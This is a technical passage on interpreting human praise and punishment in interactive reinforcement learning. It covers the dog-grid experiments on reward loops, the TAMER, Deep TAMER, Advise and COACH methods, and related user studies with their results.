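In Experiment 1a, 39 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, responded to each of the 24 possible moves on the grid. A different dog made each move, and the moves came in random order. Afterwards, participants judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing. For example, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get two praises.

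These judgements let the researchers identify loops without assuming that a praise exactly cancels a scolding. They counted a loop through the garden only if the participant thought a dog would like its mixture of praise and scolding, or a less generous one. They counted pacing along the path only if both moves earned a positive response. By this standard, 36 of the 39 participants knowingly produced at least one positive reward cycle. On the numerical scale, the six-step loop earned an average of 1.20 points before discounting, compared with 2 from the strict owner in the worked example. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found only one participant whose responses looked designed for a reward-maximising dog.

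One objection is that the scale mixed rewards, such as a biscuit, with messages, such as "good dog". Experiment 1b therefore split 80 new participants into two groups. One group's scale ran from a shock through a tap and a rub to a biscuit, and the other's from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Knowing loops appeared in the responses of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second, so participants used biscuits and shocks much as they used praise and scolding.

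### Two kinds of teacher

The average response in Experiment 1a hides two quite different ways of giving feedback. When the researchers grouped participants by the similarity of their responses, they found two large clusters, with eight people left over in smaller ones. The 15 people in one large cluster evaluated actions, praising right moves and punishing wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts.

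The 16 people in the other cluster responded to where the dog ended up. They praised any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. Ho and colleagues call this *state training*, and neither hypothesis predicted it. It fails as an incentive because it rewards pacing more than going home. If every step onto a path tile earns +1, pacing between P1 and P2 forever is worth 10 points, while going home is worth 3.44. It is also misleading as a comment on actions, as in the earlier example of the owner who praised every arrival on the path.

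Most of these people had understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned getting the dog to the house when they described the goal in their own words before it began. They may have meant to teach the dog to stay on the path first and where to go later, or they may have assumed that it could tell path from garden and would generalise from one tile to others of the same kind. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because each dog made only one move.

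The second cluster is evidence against the simple claim that praise means "correct action", but it is consistent with the broader claim that people use praise to convey information. A learner that treated all praise as a judgment of actions would misinterpret about half of the people giving it.

### Whether teachers fix the loop

A defender of the reward interpretation could reply that Experiment 1 gave teachers no chance to adjust their feedback. Parents and pet owners often reward early progress generously and cut back later. If teachers remove the loop by the time the learner has mastered the task, their final feedback might still work as an incentive.

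Experiment 2a tested this by having 37 people each train a single dog over eight "game days". The dog followed a script, though participants believed it was responding to them. It improved over five days, performed perfectly on the next two, and walked the six-step loop on the eighth. By then people were giving less praise for the early steps along the path, yet the loop still earned an average of 0.67 points. Ho and colleagues had reported earlier that 24 of the 37 participants gave the loop a net gain.

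Two perfect days might be too few for praise to fade. In Experiment 2b, 41 people trained the dog, which performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop on the twelfth. The loop's average gain fell to 0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Correct steps before the house still earned about 0.43 points of praise each.

This is the best evidence for the defender's reply, but it is weaker than it looks. Ho and colleagues (2019) argue that someone trying to remove the loop could easily have made it a clear loss, and that the test covered only one loop. A dog learning to maximise praise would also have received the more generous early signals first, and could have begun circling well before they faded. However, the scripted dog did not exploit the loop until the end, so participants had seen no reason to change their behaviour.

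Experiment 3 gave them that reason by using dogs that actually learned. In Experiment 3a, 180 people each trained one of six kinds of learner for ten days, with up to ten moves each day. Four kinds maximised reward. Two learned the value of moves by trial and error, and the other two knew the layout of the grid and could plan ahead. In each pair, one initially expected no reward from untried moves and the other expected a lot. The remaining two kinds treated each signal as evidence about which action was right.

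The researchers first used simulated teachers to check that all six could learn the task in the time available. All six learners succeeded when the teacher praised only entry to the house from the path and punished garden steps and backward steps. When the teacher also praised intermediate steps, mainly the two evidence-based learners succeeded.

Human teachers got results like those of the second simulated teacher. All six kinds of dog learned to stay on the path, but only the evidence-based ones consistently went into the house, while the others collected praise outside. Among the reward-maximising dogs, those that knew the grid, and so could plan better, completed the task less often than those that learned by trial and error.

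People did not reduce the praise that kept the dog outside. The rewards they gave for intermediate steps did not differ detectably between the reward-maximising and evidence-based dogs. They even gave slightly more of these rewards to the dogs that could plan, which were best at exploiting them.

The loops may have been hard to notice because all the dogs in Experiment 3a made a random move a fifth of the time. Experiment 3b removed the random moves, tested another 180 people, and found the same result more clearly. In the last four days, the odds that a reward-maximising dog was on the path were about 27 to 1, so teachers had taught that part of the task very well. They were still much less successful at getting it through the door.

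Experiment 3c replaced the dog with Alex, a virtual four-year-old with muddy feet who had to walk to the bathroom on the wooden floor and avoid a white carpet. Participants could now respond with harsh scolding, mild scolding, nothing, mild praise or high praise. As before, the 180 new participants trained the evidence-based learners more successfully and did not reduce praise for the others.

Together these experiments answer the defender's reply for short periods of training. They don't show whether people would adapt after more than about a hundred signals, or if someone explained how the learner worked. The researchers chose a grid on which sensible comments on actions produce a loop, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often loops arise in other tasks. Their learners also had no preferences of their own, whereas a dog that disliked walking might give up its laps and go indoors.

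### Praise and punishment as messages

Real dogs and children readily learn to maximise rewards, yet people still manage to teach them. Ho and colleagues (2019) suggest that dogs and children probably understand some feedback as communication, although their experiments tested only teachers. Dogs, unlike wolves, are sensitive to eye contact and other signs that a person means to communicate, which gives the suggestion some support.

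Praise also has lasting effects that the reward interpretation explains poorly. *Social is special* (Ho and colleagues) gives the example of a toddler whose mother encourages her to open a box and then leaves the room. If the encouragement was the reward, the child has no reason to continue after her mother leaves, but she has good reason to if she took it to mean that she was close to succeeding. A reward-maximising dog would likewise have no reason to follow the route it was trained to take once it learns that the owner has stopped responding, because every route is then worth zero.

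People can even react badly to praise. In psychological studies that Ho and colleagues (2019) review, people took praise well and criticism badly when they thought the teacher did not know their ability. The pattern reversed when they thought the teacher did know it. Praise from a teacher who knows a pupil's ability may suggest that the teacher expected little. A learner that only adds up positive and negative numbers cannot represent this difference.

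*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four later experiments on punishment. People expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they prefer the harmless kind. They also look for the message in a punishment, and expect it to teach more when the message is easier to work out. If punishment worked only as an incentive, a harmless punishment should have little effect. These findings concern what people expect of punishment, which is weaker evidence about how much anyone learns from it.

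The two functions are hard to separate completely. Ho and colleagues (2019) point out that if praise and punishment were arbitrary signs, a teacher could just as easily use a shock to mean "right" and a biscuit to mean "wrong". Hardly anyone would find that natural, so the biscuit's meaning seems to depend partly on its being pleasant.

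## Praise interpreted as a verdict on the last action

Under the *verdict interpretation*, praise means that the action the agent has just taken was right in that situation, and a scolding means that it was wrong. This meaning does not depend on the agent's habits, so praise for going up from P2 means the same for a dog that always goes up as for one that turns back half the time. The learner also has no reason to collect praise, because praise is only a sign of good behaviour and has no value of its own.

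Methods that treat praise as a verdict on the last action can be numeric or probabilistic. TAMER, the best-known numeric method, predicts how strongly the teacher would praise each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. Advise, a probabilistic method, calculates how likely each action is to be right.

### How TAMER learns

*TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) is based on the fact that a person who judges an action has usually already thought about its consequences. An owner praises the step up from P1 because it leads towards the house. If the dog added the praise it expected later in the walk to this praise, it would count the step's consequences twice.

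A signal can therefore serve as a label for the action it follows, and the agent can use *supervised learning*, in which a program learns from labelled examples. It describes each combination of state and action by a list of numbers, its *features* $\phi(s,a)$, and predicts the teacher's signal by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results:

$$\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

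The agent then repeats the following steps:

1. It checks whether the teacher has sent a signal $h$ since the last action.
2. If so, it subtracts its prediction from the signal to get the error, $h - \hat H(s,a)$.
3. It corrects the weights by a fraction $\alpha$ of that error: $w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - \hat H(s,a))\,\phi(s,a)$.
4. It looks at the new state and predicts the signal for every action available there.
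5. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

In the simplest version for the dog, each of the 24 moves has its own weight, starting at 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first praise of +1 for going up from P1 raises the prediction to 0.5, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. Milder praise of +0.5 would then lower it to about 0.69. The same arithmetic led the TurtleBot in the earlier example to abandon a correct behaviour after its trainer approved of it.

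The agent leaves its predictions unchanged when the teacher is silent, since the teacher may be looking away or may have finished teaching. It also does not explore at random. It repeats the action with the best predicted feedback until scolding lowers that prediction below another action's, then tries the other action. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found this sufficient in their tests, but point out that it fails if the teacher doesn't know about a good action.

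### Spreading a signal over recent actions

When an agent acts too fast for its teacher to judge each action separately, TAMER relies on an assumed distribution of human reaction times, $f(x)$. Each recent action receives a share of the credit equal to the probability that the teacher was responding to it. For an action that began $t_i$ seconds before the signal and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, the share is

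$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx.$$

For Mountain Car, where the car acted about every 0.15 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. A signal that arrives just as an action ends is then divided as follows.

| Action began | Action ended | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s before the signal | at the signal | 0% |
| 0.30 s before | 0.15 s before | 25% |
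| 0.45 s before | 0.30 s before | 37.5% |
| 0.60 s before | 0.45 s before | 37.5% |

The agent multiplies its prediction for each action by that action's share, adds up the results, and compares the total with the signal. It then corrects the weights in proportion to the shares. One instance of praise may therefore also raise the predictions for two neighbouring actions that the teacher was not praising. Over many signals the neighbours vary while the praised action keeps appearing in the window, so its prediction should rise most. This works less well if the same neighbour always comes before or after the praised action.

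### Tetris, Mountain Car and bowling

In the first test of TAMER, nine people taught agents to play Tetris. Five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. The agent chose where each piece should land and placed less than one piece per second, so the trainers could judge every placement. It described the board by 22 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. After two practice runs, the trainers produced agents that cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game.

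| Learner | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines at its peak | Games to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

Knox and Stone describe this as more than ten times faster than the best autonomous learners of the time. The comparison is fair if the goal is to reach a modest standard quickly, though one discarded version of the relational learner cleared about 42 lines in its third game before getting worse. The table also shows that TAMER's peak performance was low. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought the agent could not improve further.

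The teachers may not have caused that ceiling. Some of the far better players used the same features, so Knox and Stone suspect the learning rule, which keeps the fraction $\alpha$ constant throughout training. A weighted sum of the 22 features may also be able to express a good way to play but not how much a person would praise each placement. The experiment did not test which explanation is correct.

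The Mountain Car results were less dramatic. Nineteen people trained the car, and Knox and Stone compared it with two versions of Sarsa, a standard learner that used the environment's reward. TAMER outperformed the version tuned for quick results throughout. It beat the version tuned for 20 attempts during the first five attempts, and then the two performed about equally. Cars taught by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

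TAMER's simple model cannot handle raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network and taught the agent to play the Atari game Bowling. The network's input was the two latest screens, which contain 51,200 numbers, and the agent had four possible actions. Fifteen minutes of human feedback could not train the whole network, so the researchers first trained one part to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct them. During the lesson, they trained only a small second part, which predicted the teacher's signal for each action from those 100 numbers.

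The agent also reused its feedback. People sent a signal about once every 25 steps, but the agent stored every signal and went back over a sample of them every ten steps. Its training error for a given action and signal was

$$\ell = c\,\big[\hat H(s,a) - h\big]^2,$$

where $c$ is again the probability that the signal referred to that action. Warnell and colleagues allowed delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds. At about 20 steps per second, each signal was spread over roughly 76 actions, with about 1.3% of the credit for each.

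Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after ten minutes of practice. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes and a professional games tester's score after 15. Six of the nine trainers produced agents that outplayed them. Five other people trained the original TAMER on the same images, and it learned nothing useful. Two deep reinforcement learning methods of the time also failed to learn the game well after at least 50 million steps.

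Bowling suited the method because a watcher can easily see whether the ball is heading for the pins, while the game's own score comes late. The method made learning the game much more sample-efficient but required substantial human effort. A session took around 1,000 signals, or about one a second, which is ten times the hundred or so that the few-shot preference study treated as manageable. However, pressing a key while watching a game is much less work than comparing two recordings, so a limit on the number of one kind of signal does not directly apply to the other.

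### Ignoring the future removes the loop

A TAMER agent in effect uses a discount factor of 0, since it compares only the signals it expects for its next action. Suppose again that the owner marks each step right (+1) or wrong (−1). At P4 the dog predicts +1 for going right into the house and −1 for turning down or left, so it goes in. The reward-maximising dog accepted scoldings in the garden to earn praise on its next lap, but the TAMER dog never chooses a scolded move when a praised one is available.

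The total praise around a loop therefore has no effect. The owner only needs to praise the right move on each tile more than the alternatives, but must do this for every tile, or at least every kind of tile the dog can recognise.

This can make the dog much slower to get home when the owner praises only entry to the house and scolds only steps into the garden. A dog that plans ahead goes straight home in four moves. A TAMER dog predicts feedback of 0 for both forward and backward steps at P2 and P3, so if it breaks ties at random, it takes an average of ten moves. On a straight path of 20 tiles, it would take an average of 362 moves instead of 20.

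Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called loops that earn net praise the "positive circuits" problem. They returned to it in a larger study, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), and noticed that nearly all earlier projects had used learners that looked only a short way ahead. Cobot's discount factor was 0.7. The prosthetic arm's was 0.99, which seems far-sighted, but the arm took a step every 5 milliseconds, so praise one second away counted for only $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13, of its full value. The successes of the reward interpretation thus came partly from learners that barely acted on it, because they gave little weight to future praise.

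To test the effect of looking ahead, Knox and Stone had people on Mechanical Turk train a simulated robot to reach a goal in a maze of 30 tiles. The robot fitted a TAMER model of each person's signals and planned its route as if the predicted signals were rewards. The researchers assigned each person a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and analysed 42 of the sessions. The further ahead the robot looked, the less often it reached the goal, although the difference between 0 and 0.7 was too small to be reliable. In 35 of the 42 sessions, the person gave net praise for at least one loop through the maze.

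Trainers of the most far-sighted robots had to punish more than they praised, and the robots that never reached the goal received the largest proportion of praise. One trainer reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

In another experiment, reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start, and the robot counted the praise it would receive on the next trip. With this change, robots with a discount factor of 0.99 learned at least as well as short-sighted ones. In the dog's grid, the same change makes the target route worth more than any loop through the garden. If the walk home restarts at P1, every move on the target route earns +1 forever, which is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, while the best loop is still worth only about 5.76.

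The far-sighted robots also learned something about where the goal was, whereas a robot that treats praise purely as a verdict learns only which moves earned approval. Knox and Stone started each robot that had learned the route from ten different tiles off that route. Of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, nine of the 19 found another way, while no robot with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

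These good results depended on a planner that could reconsider every tile about 40 times per move. A planner that focused on tiles near the robot, as planners in large tasks usually must, did much worse. Knox and Stone therefore recommend short-sighted learning for present applications and far-sighted learning as a research goal. Their results show that looking only one action ahead is safe with the praise people give, but not that people mean it as a verdict on the last action, because other interpretations also avoid adding up future praise.

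### Advise and the probability that an action is right

TAMER predicts a number but does not record how certain the prediction is. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues proposed Advise in *Policy Shaping*, which calculates that certainty from a count of praises and scoldings. Advise assumes that the teacher knows the right answer, but that each signal reaches the agent correctly only with probability $C$, independently of the others.

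Suppose the dog has received $p$ praises and $q$ scoldings for one move. If the move is right, each praise is a correct signal and each scolding an error, so the probability of this record is proportional to $C^p(1-C)^q$. If the move is wrong, it is proportional to $(1-C)^pC^q$. When both possibilities are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the move is right:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^p(1-C)^q}{C^p(1-C)^q + (1-C)^pC^q}$$

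Dividing the top and bottom by $C^q(1-C)^q$ leaves only the surplus of praises over scoldings, $d = p - q$:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}$$

With a teacher who is right 70% of the time, one praise makes the dog 70% sure and three make it 93% sure. Ten praises and seven scoldings also make it 93% sure, because praises still outnumber scoldings by three.

The surplus the dog needs grows quickly as the teacher becomes less accurate. The last column below shows the average number of signals the dog needs before praises outnumber scoldings, or the reverse, by that surplus.

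| Teacher's accuracy | Surplus for at least 95% certainty | Certainty at that surplus | Average signals for one move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 98.8% | 2.4 |
| 70% | 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 |
| 60% | 8 | 96.2% | 37 |

Judging all 24 moves separately would take about 59 signals from the most accurate of these teachers and almost 900 from the least accurate.

The formula treats each move on its own, so several moves from one tile could all be right. If only one can be, praise for one move is also evidence against the others. Griffith and colleagues give the weight of each action in that case as

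$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{d_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j \ne a} d_j},$$

where $d_a$ is the surplus for that action and the sum covers the surpluses of all the others. At P2 the dog can go up, down or right. One praise for going up and one scolding for going right, with $C = 0.7$, give probabilities of 62% for up, 27% for down and 11% for right. Nobody has commented on going down, yet its probability has fallen from a third.

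### Combining the teacher with the agent's own experience

Advise works alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. In the tests by Griffith and colleagues, the agent kept a range of plausible values for each action, based on the rewards it had received from the environment. By drawing repeatedly from those ranges and counting how often each action came out best, it obtained its own probabilities, $\pi_R$. It then multiplied them by the teacher's and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

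$$\pi(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a) \times \pi_F(s,a)$$

On the grid, this lets each source supply information the other lacks. The reward for reaching the house doesn't favor going up or right from P2, because both lead there in three moves. Suppose the dog's own experience gives 45% to each and 10% to going down. Multiplying by the teacher's probabilities gives 78% for up, 14% for right and 7% for down.

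Feedback from a teacher known to be right half the time would give every action equal weight and leave the agent's own probabilities unchanged. Feedback from a reliable teacher has a large effect at first, which fades as the agent becomes more certain from its own experience. For this to work, the probabilities from the feedback and from the agent's experience must both reflect the actual uncertainty. The learner that Griffith and colleagues used tended to become certain too soon, so they had to tune its exploration by hand.

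The experiments compared Advise with three methods that first turn feedback into a number. *Reward shaping* adds that number to the environment's reward. *Action biasing* adds it to the agent's scores only when the agent chooses an action. *Control sharing* sometimes replaces the agent's choice with the action that has the best feedback. The tests used Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid and Frogger on a four-by-four grid, with a simulated teacher. Each result averages 500 runs of 300 games.

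When the teacher commented on every move and never made a mistake, Advise gained more than the other methods. On a scale where 0 is the result without a teacher and higher scores mean more reward, it scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, compared with 0.58 for action biasing, 0.54 for reward shaping and 0.34 for control sharing. In Frogger, it scored 0.45, and the next-best method scored 0.16.

Advise had its clearest advantage when the teacher was very poor. With only 55% of signals correct, it scored −0.01 in Pac-Man, so the teacher did almost no harm. Action biasing scored −0.33, reward shaping −0.47 and control sharing −2.87. However, with feedback on half the moves and 80% accuracy, action biasing scored higher than Advise, at 0.25 compared with 0.13.

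This comparison favoured Advise. The simulated teacher made independent errors, as the formula assumes, and the agent knew the error rate. Griffith and colleagues had tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings when the feedback got worse. They also changed the games slightly so that each state had only one best action. In a further test, they gave the agent wrong values of $C$ for a teacher who was right 80% of the time. With an estimate of 55%, the agent wasted most of the feedback, while an estimate of 100% happened to speed up learning in these games. But they warn that overestimating a teacher can leave the agent with a poor policy when feedback is rare.

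Advise also counts signals separately for each state, so it needs feedback in every new state. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network to generalise across states, treating each signal as a noisy observation of a hidden true verdict. In simulation, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

### Three difficult teachers

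Reviewers for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Policy Shaping*, questioned the assumptions behind Advise before the paper was published. They suggested that teachers might know several right actions, make systematic errors, or respond late. The dog's grid shows how much each problem matters.

**Several moves are right.** Suppose the owner no longer minds the garden and is happy with any shortest route, so that up and right are both correct from P2. A TAMER dog learns a positive prediction for whichever it tries first and has no reason to change, which is fine. The one-right-action form of Advise also leads to a good choice, but its probabilities are wrong. If the dog has received five praises for going up, two for going right and none for going down, this form assigns a 92% probability to up being correct and only 7% to right. The form that judges moves separately assigns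 84% to right, because it doesn't treat praise for one move as criticism of another.

In their reply to the reviewers, Griffith and colleagues defend the assumption that only one action is right because it lets the agent learn more from each signal. They add that if several actions are praised, all of them still become more likely than the bad ones, but more slowly. The assumption seems reasonable when the agent needs just one good action, but is riskier if the agent may later have to fall back on the second-best.

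Advise counts repeated praise as new evidence even when the teacher is repeating the same mistake. Suppose the owner is right about 90% of moves but has misremembered the grid and always praises one particular step into the garden. After five praises, Advise assigns a 99.998% probability to that step being right. The correct figure is still 90%, because asking the same mistaken person again provides no new information. The agent's own experience would then have to favour another move by about 59,000 to 1 to overrule the feedback. TAMER can't use its own experience to overrule the feedback, because it learns only from the teacher.

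Late feedback can cause the same problem. If the delay varies at random, some signals are credited to the wrong move, which only makes the teacher look less accurate. If the dog always makes the same move next, each signal adds to the same error. Advise has no way to spread credit over recent actions.

One reviewer asked about shaping, in which animal trainers stop rewarding early steps as the animal progresses. The early praise applies to a stage of training, not to the final behaviour. Griffith and colleagues replied that such feedback guides exploration and that the agent will eventually learn the right behaviour from reward. This answer works only if the environment rewards the final behaviour.

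**The owner praises any permissible step.** Many teachers in the first dog experiment praised any step onto the path, even one away from the house. A TAMER dog taught this way repeats the first praised move it tries at each of P2, P3 and P4, so it learns to go home only if all three moves happen to be towards the house. If it breaks ties at random, only one dog in eight learns this, and the rest pace up and down the path. Ignoring future praise removes the incentive to go round in circles but gives the dog no information about which direction to take.

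Advise can handle this if the house also provides a reward. With three praises each for up and down, three scoldings for right, and the same experience as before, the version that judges moves separately gives 77% for up, 17% for down and 6% for right. The teacher's signals steer the dog away from the garden, and the reward favours up over down. The version that assumes only one correct action is less safe, because the dog collects more praise for turning back each time it does so. With six praises for going down and three for going up, this version would favour down by almost 13 to 1.

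These calculations use invented teachers, and the published tests of Advise described here used simulated ones. A later study tried it with 26 people.

### Whether the size of a praise matters

TAMER uses the size of a signal, while Advise records only whether it was positive or negative. Even with two keys worth +1 and −1, TAMER's trainers could vary the strength of their approval by pressing a key several times. Advise discards useful information if people use these differences consistently, but TAMER learns from noise if they don't.

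In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people on Mechanical Turk to judge a robot arm trying to press a button. Half could answer only good or bad, and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10. Each person watched 200 three-second clips without being told that the second hundred repeated the first, so the researchers could check how consistently each person rated the same clips.

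| Kind of signal | Average agreement between the two viewings |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10, exactly the same score | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% |

Two scores chosen evenly at random would agree to within two points only 40% of the time, whereas two random good-or-bad answers would agree 50% of the time. By this rough comparison, scores are no less consistent than good-or-bad answers. Scoring also took almost no extra time, as sessions lasted just under 30 minutes in both groups.

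The binary figure gives an idea of how accurate the feedback to Advise might be. If each person had a fixed opinion of every clip and made independent errors, 76.3% agreement would correspond to a $C$ of about 0.86. Repeated errors would raise agreement without making anyone more accurate, so the true $C$ could be lower. People's standards also changed between viewings. After a correction for multiple tests, 15 of the 45 people giving verdicts and 27 of the 45 giving scores had significantly changed their pattern of answers by the second viewing.

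People also used the scale in different ways, so a 6 might be praise from one person and criticism from another. Yu and colleagues wrote a filter called STEADY to account for this. It splits a person's first 20 scores at their average into a high group and a low group. It then adds each new score to whichever group keeps the two further apart, and treats the high group as praise and the low group as criticism. Scores count for more the further they are from the other group.

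The researchers then trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's answers and tested it ten times on the real robot. On a scale from −50 to 14, agents trained on filtered scores averaged 4.22 points more than those trained on good-or-bad answers, and 5.12 more than those trained on scores with only the midpoint of 5 subtracted. Unfiltered scores were therefore no better than good-or-bad answers. Agents trained on filtered scores also outperformed those trained using two simpler ways of turning scores into verdicts, by 4.99 and 6.07 points.

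The strength of praise therefore seems to carry information, but only relative to the habits of the person giving it. Yu and colleagues did not test STEADY's division into praise and criticism without its adjusted strengths, so part of the improvement could have come from a better dividing line. People also scored recorded clips and never saw the robot respond to their scores. A teacher watching a pupil improve may well start to use the scale differently.

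## Praise interpreted as a comparison with current behaviour

A teacher who watches a pupil improve may judge each action against the pupil's usual standard. Under the *advantage interpretation*, praise means that an action was better than what the agent would normally do in that situation, and a scolding means that it was worse. The signal is then an estimate of the advantage:

$$f_t \approx A_\pi(s_t,a_t)$$

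School grades work similarly. As Wang (2020) points out in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, a B may delight a student who usually gets Cs and disappoint one who usually gets an A+.

### Praise for one dog, a scolding for another

At P2 the dog has three possible moves. Suppose the owner values going up at 10, going back down to P1 at 5 because it at least spares the flowers, and turning right into the garden at 0. If the owner's signals equal the advantage, they depend on the dog's current behaviour.

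| What the dog usually does at P2 | Signal for turning right (worth 0) | Signal for going down (worth 5) | Signal for going up (worth 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns right | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Always goes down | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Always goes up | −10 | −5 | 0 |

Going down earns +5 for a dog that always tramples the flowers and −5 for one that always goes up. The order of the moves and the gaps between them are the same in each row, and only the zero point shifts. The dog can therefore safely compare signals from the same stage of training, but not from different stages.

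A learner that treats signals as fixed ratings of its moves makes the unsafe comparison. Suppose a dog that always turns right starts averaging the signals it receives for each move. It tries going down, gets +5 and adopts the new habit. Later it tries going up and gets +5 again, because up is five points better than down. It now rates the two moves equally, although going up is worth twice as much. Once it always goes up, the owner's signal drops to 0. If the dog includes that 0 in its average for going up, the average falls to 2.5 and the dog goes back to turning round at P2.

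Advise would be wrong in a different way. If the owner responds to going down with praise five times early in training and with scolding five times later, the signals cancel out. Advise then estimates a 50% chance that the move is right, as if the owner had answered at random, even though every signal was exact.

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that advantage signals match the feedback that behaviour analysis teaches animal trainers to give. Trainers learn to praise a good action less as it becomes a habit and to respond more strongly to larger changes. They also learn to praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then punish it once the animal can do better.

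### Three reactions to the same walk

To find out whether untrained people also do this, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog on a grid of two rows and five columns. The dog started in the bottom row, one tile from the left end, and had to reach the bottom right corner as fast as possible without touching the two green tiles in between. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples.

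- A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles in three moves.
- An alright dog stepped left, went up, and followed the top row to the goal in seven moves.
- A good dog went up at once and reached the goal in five.

Participants responded to every move in three walks, using a slider from −50 to 50 with "do nothing" at 0. In the first two walks, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the signals for the first step of that route, which went left, away from the goal.

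| Dog's first two walks | Mean signal | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, so it improved | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Alright, so it stayed the same | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Good, so it got worse | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The table uses Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which rank the responses by size. A Kruskal–Wallis test also showed a difference among the three groups (p < 0.01). In pairwise Mann–Whitney tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, the group with the improving dog differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ reliably from each other.

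This is stronger evidence than the earlier observation that praise tapers off during training. Tired teachers also give less praise, but tiredness doesn't explain why participants in one group praised the same step that those in another scolded. The amount of work is also evidence against tiredness. Before the critical step, participants had judged 6 moves by the bad dog, 10 by the good dog or 14 by the alright dog, and those who had judged the most moves gave the strongest average response.

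The results support the advantage formula less well than the general claim that feedback depends on the agent's policy. If a dog always steps left, the formula gives that step an advantage of 0 because it matches the dog's usual behaviour, yet participants scolded the dog. The formula also predicts that participants would scold the good dog's lapse most harshly, but they did not. Participants may have been annoyed that the dog that always stepped left had ignored their earlier signals, or they may have considered both how the step compared with the dog's usual behaviour and the fact that stepping left is wrong for any dog.

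People in the group with the improving dog also disagreed with each other. Half gave +24 or more, but the mean was 9.8, so the other half must have averaged below zero. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part, and the comparison covers only one step in one task.

The later dog experiments by Ho and colleagues (2019) also count against a strict version of the interpretation. People still praised correct steps after seven days of perfect behaviour, when those steps had zero advantage.

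### A learning rule with the teacher as critic

MacGlashan and colleagues built the advantage interpretation into a learning method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). The teacher replaces the critic, the component of an actor-critic method that judges how each action turned out.

The method adjusts the policy's parameters, $\theta$, which could be a preference score for each of the dog's moves. Let $\rho$ be the average return that the policy earns from the start. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999, gives the change in $\theta$ that raises $\rho$ fastest:

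$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho = \sum_s d_\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi(a \mid s)\,Q_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ measures how often the agent visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. We can derive a rule for a single feedback signal from this formula in three steps.

1. Multiply and divide each term by $\pi(a \mid s)$. The inner sum becomes an average over the actions the agent takes, so the agent can follow the gradient on average by learning from one action at a time.
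2. Subtract from $Q_\pi(s,a)$ any quantity $v(s)$ that is the same for every action. The probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0 and the subtraction does not affect the average. Choosing $v(s) = V_\pi(s)$ turns the action value into the advantage.
3. Put the teacher's signal where the advantage was.

The result is the COACH update, with learning rate $\alpha$:

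$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,f_t\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)} = \alpha\,f_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

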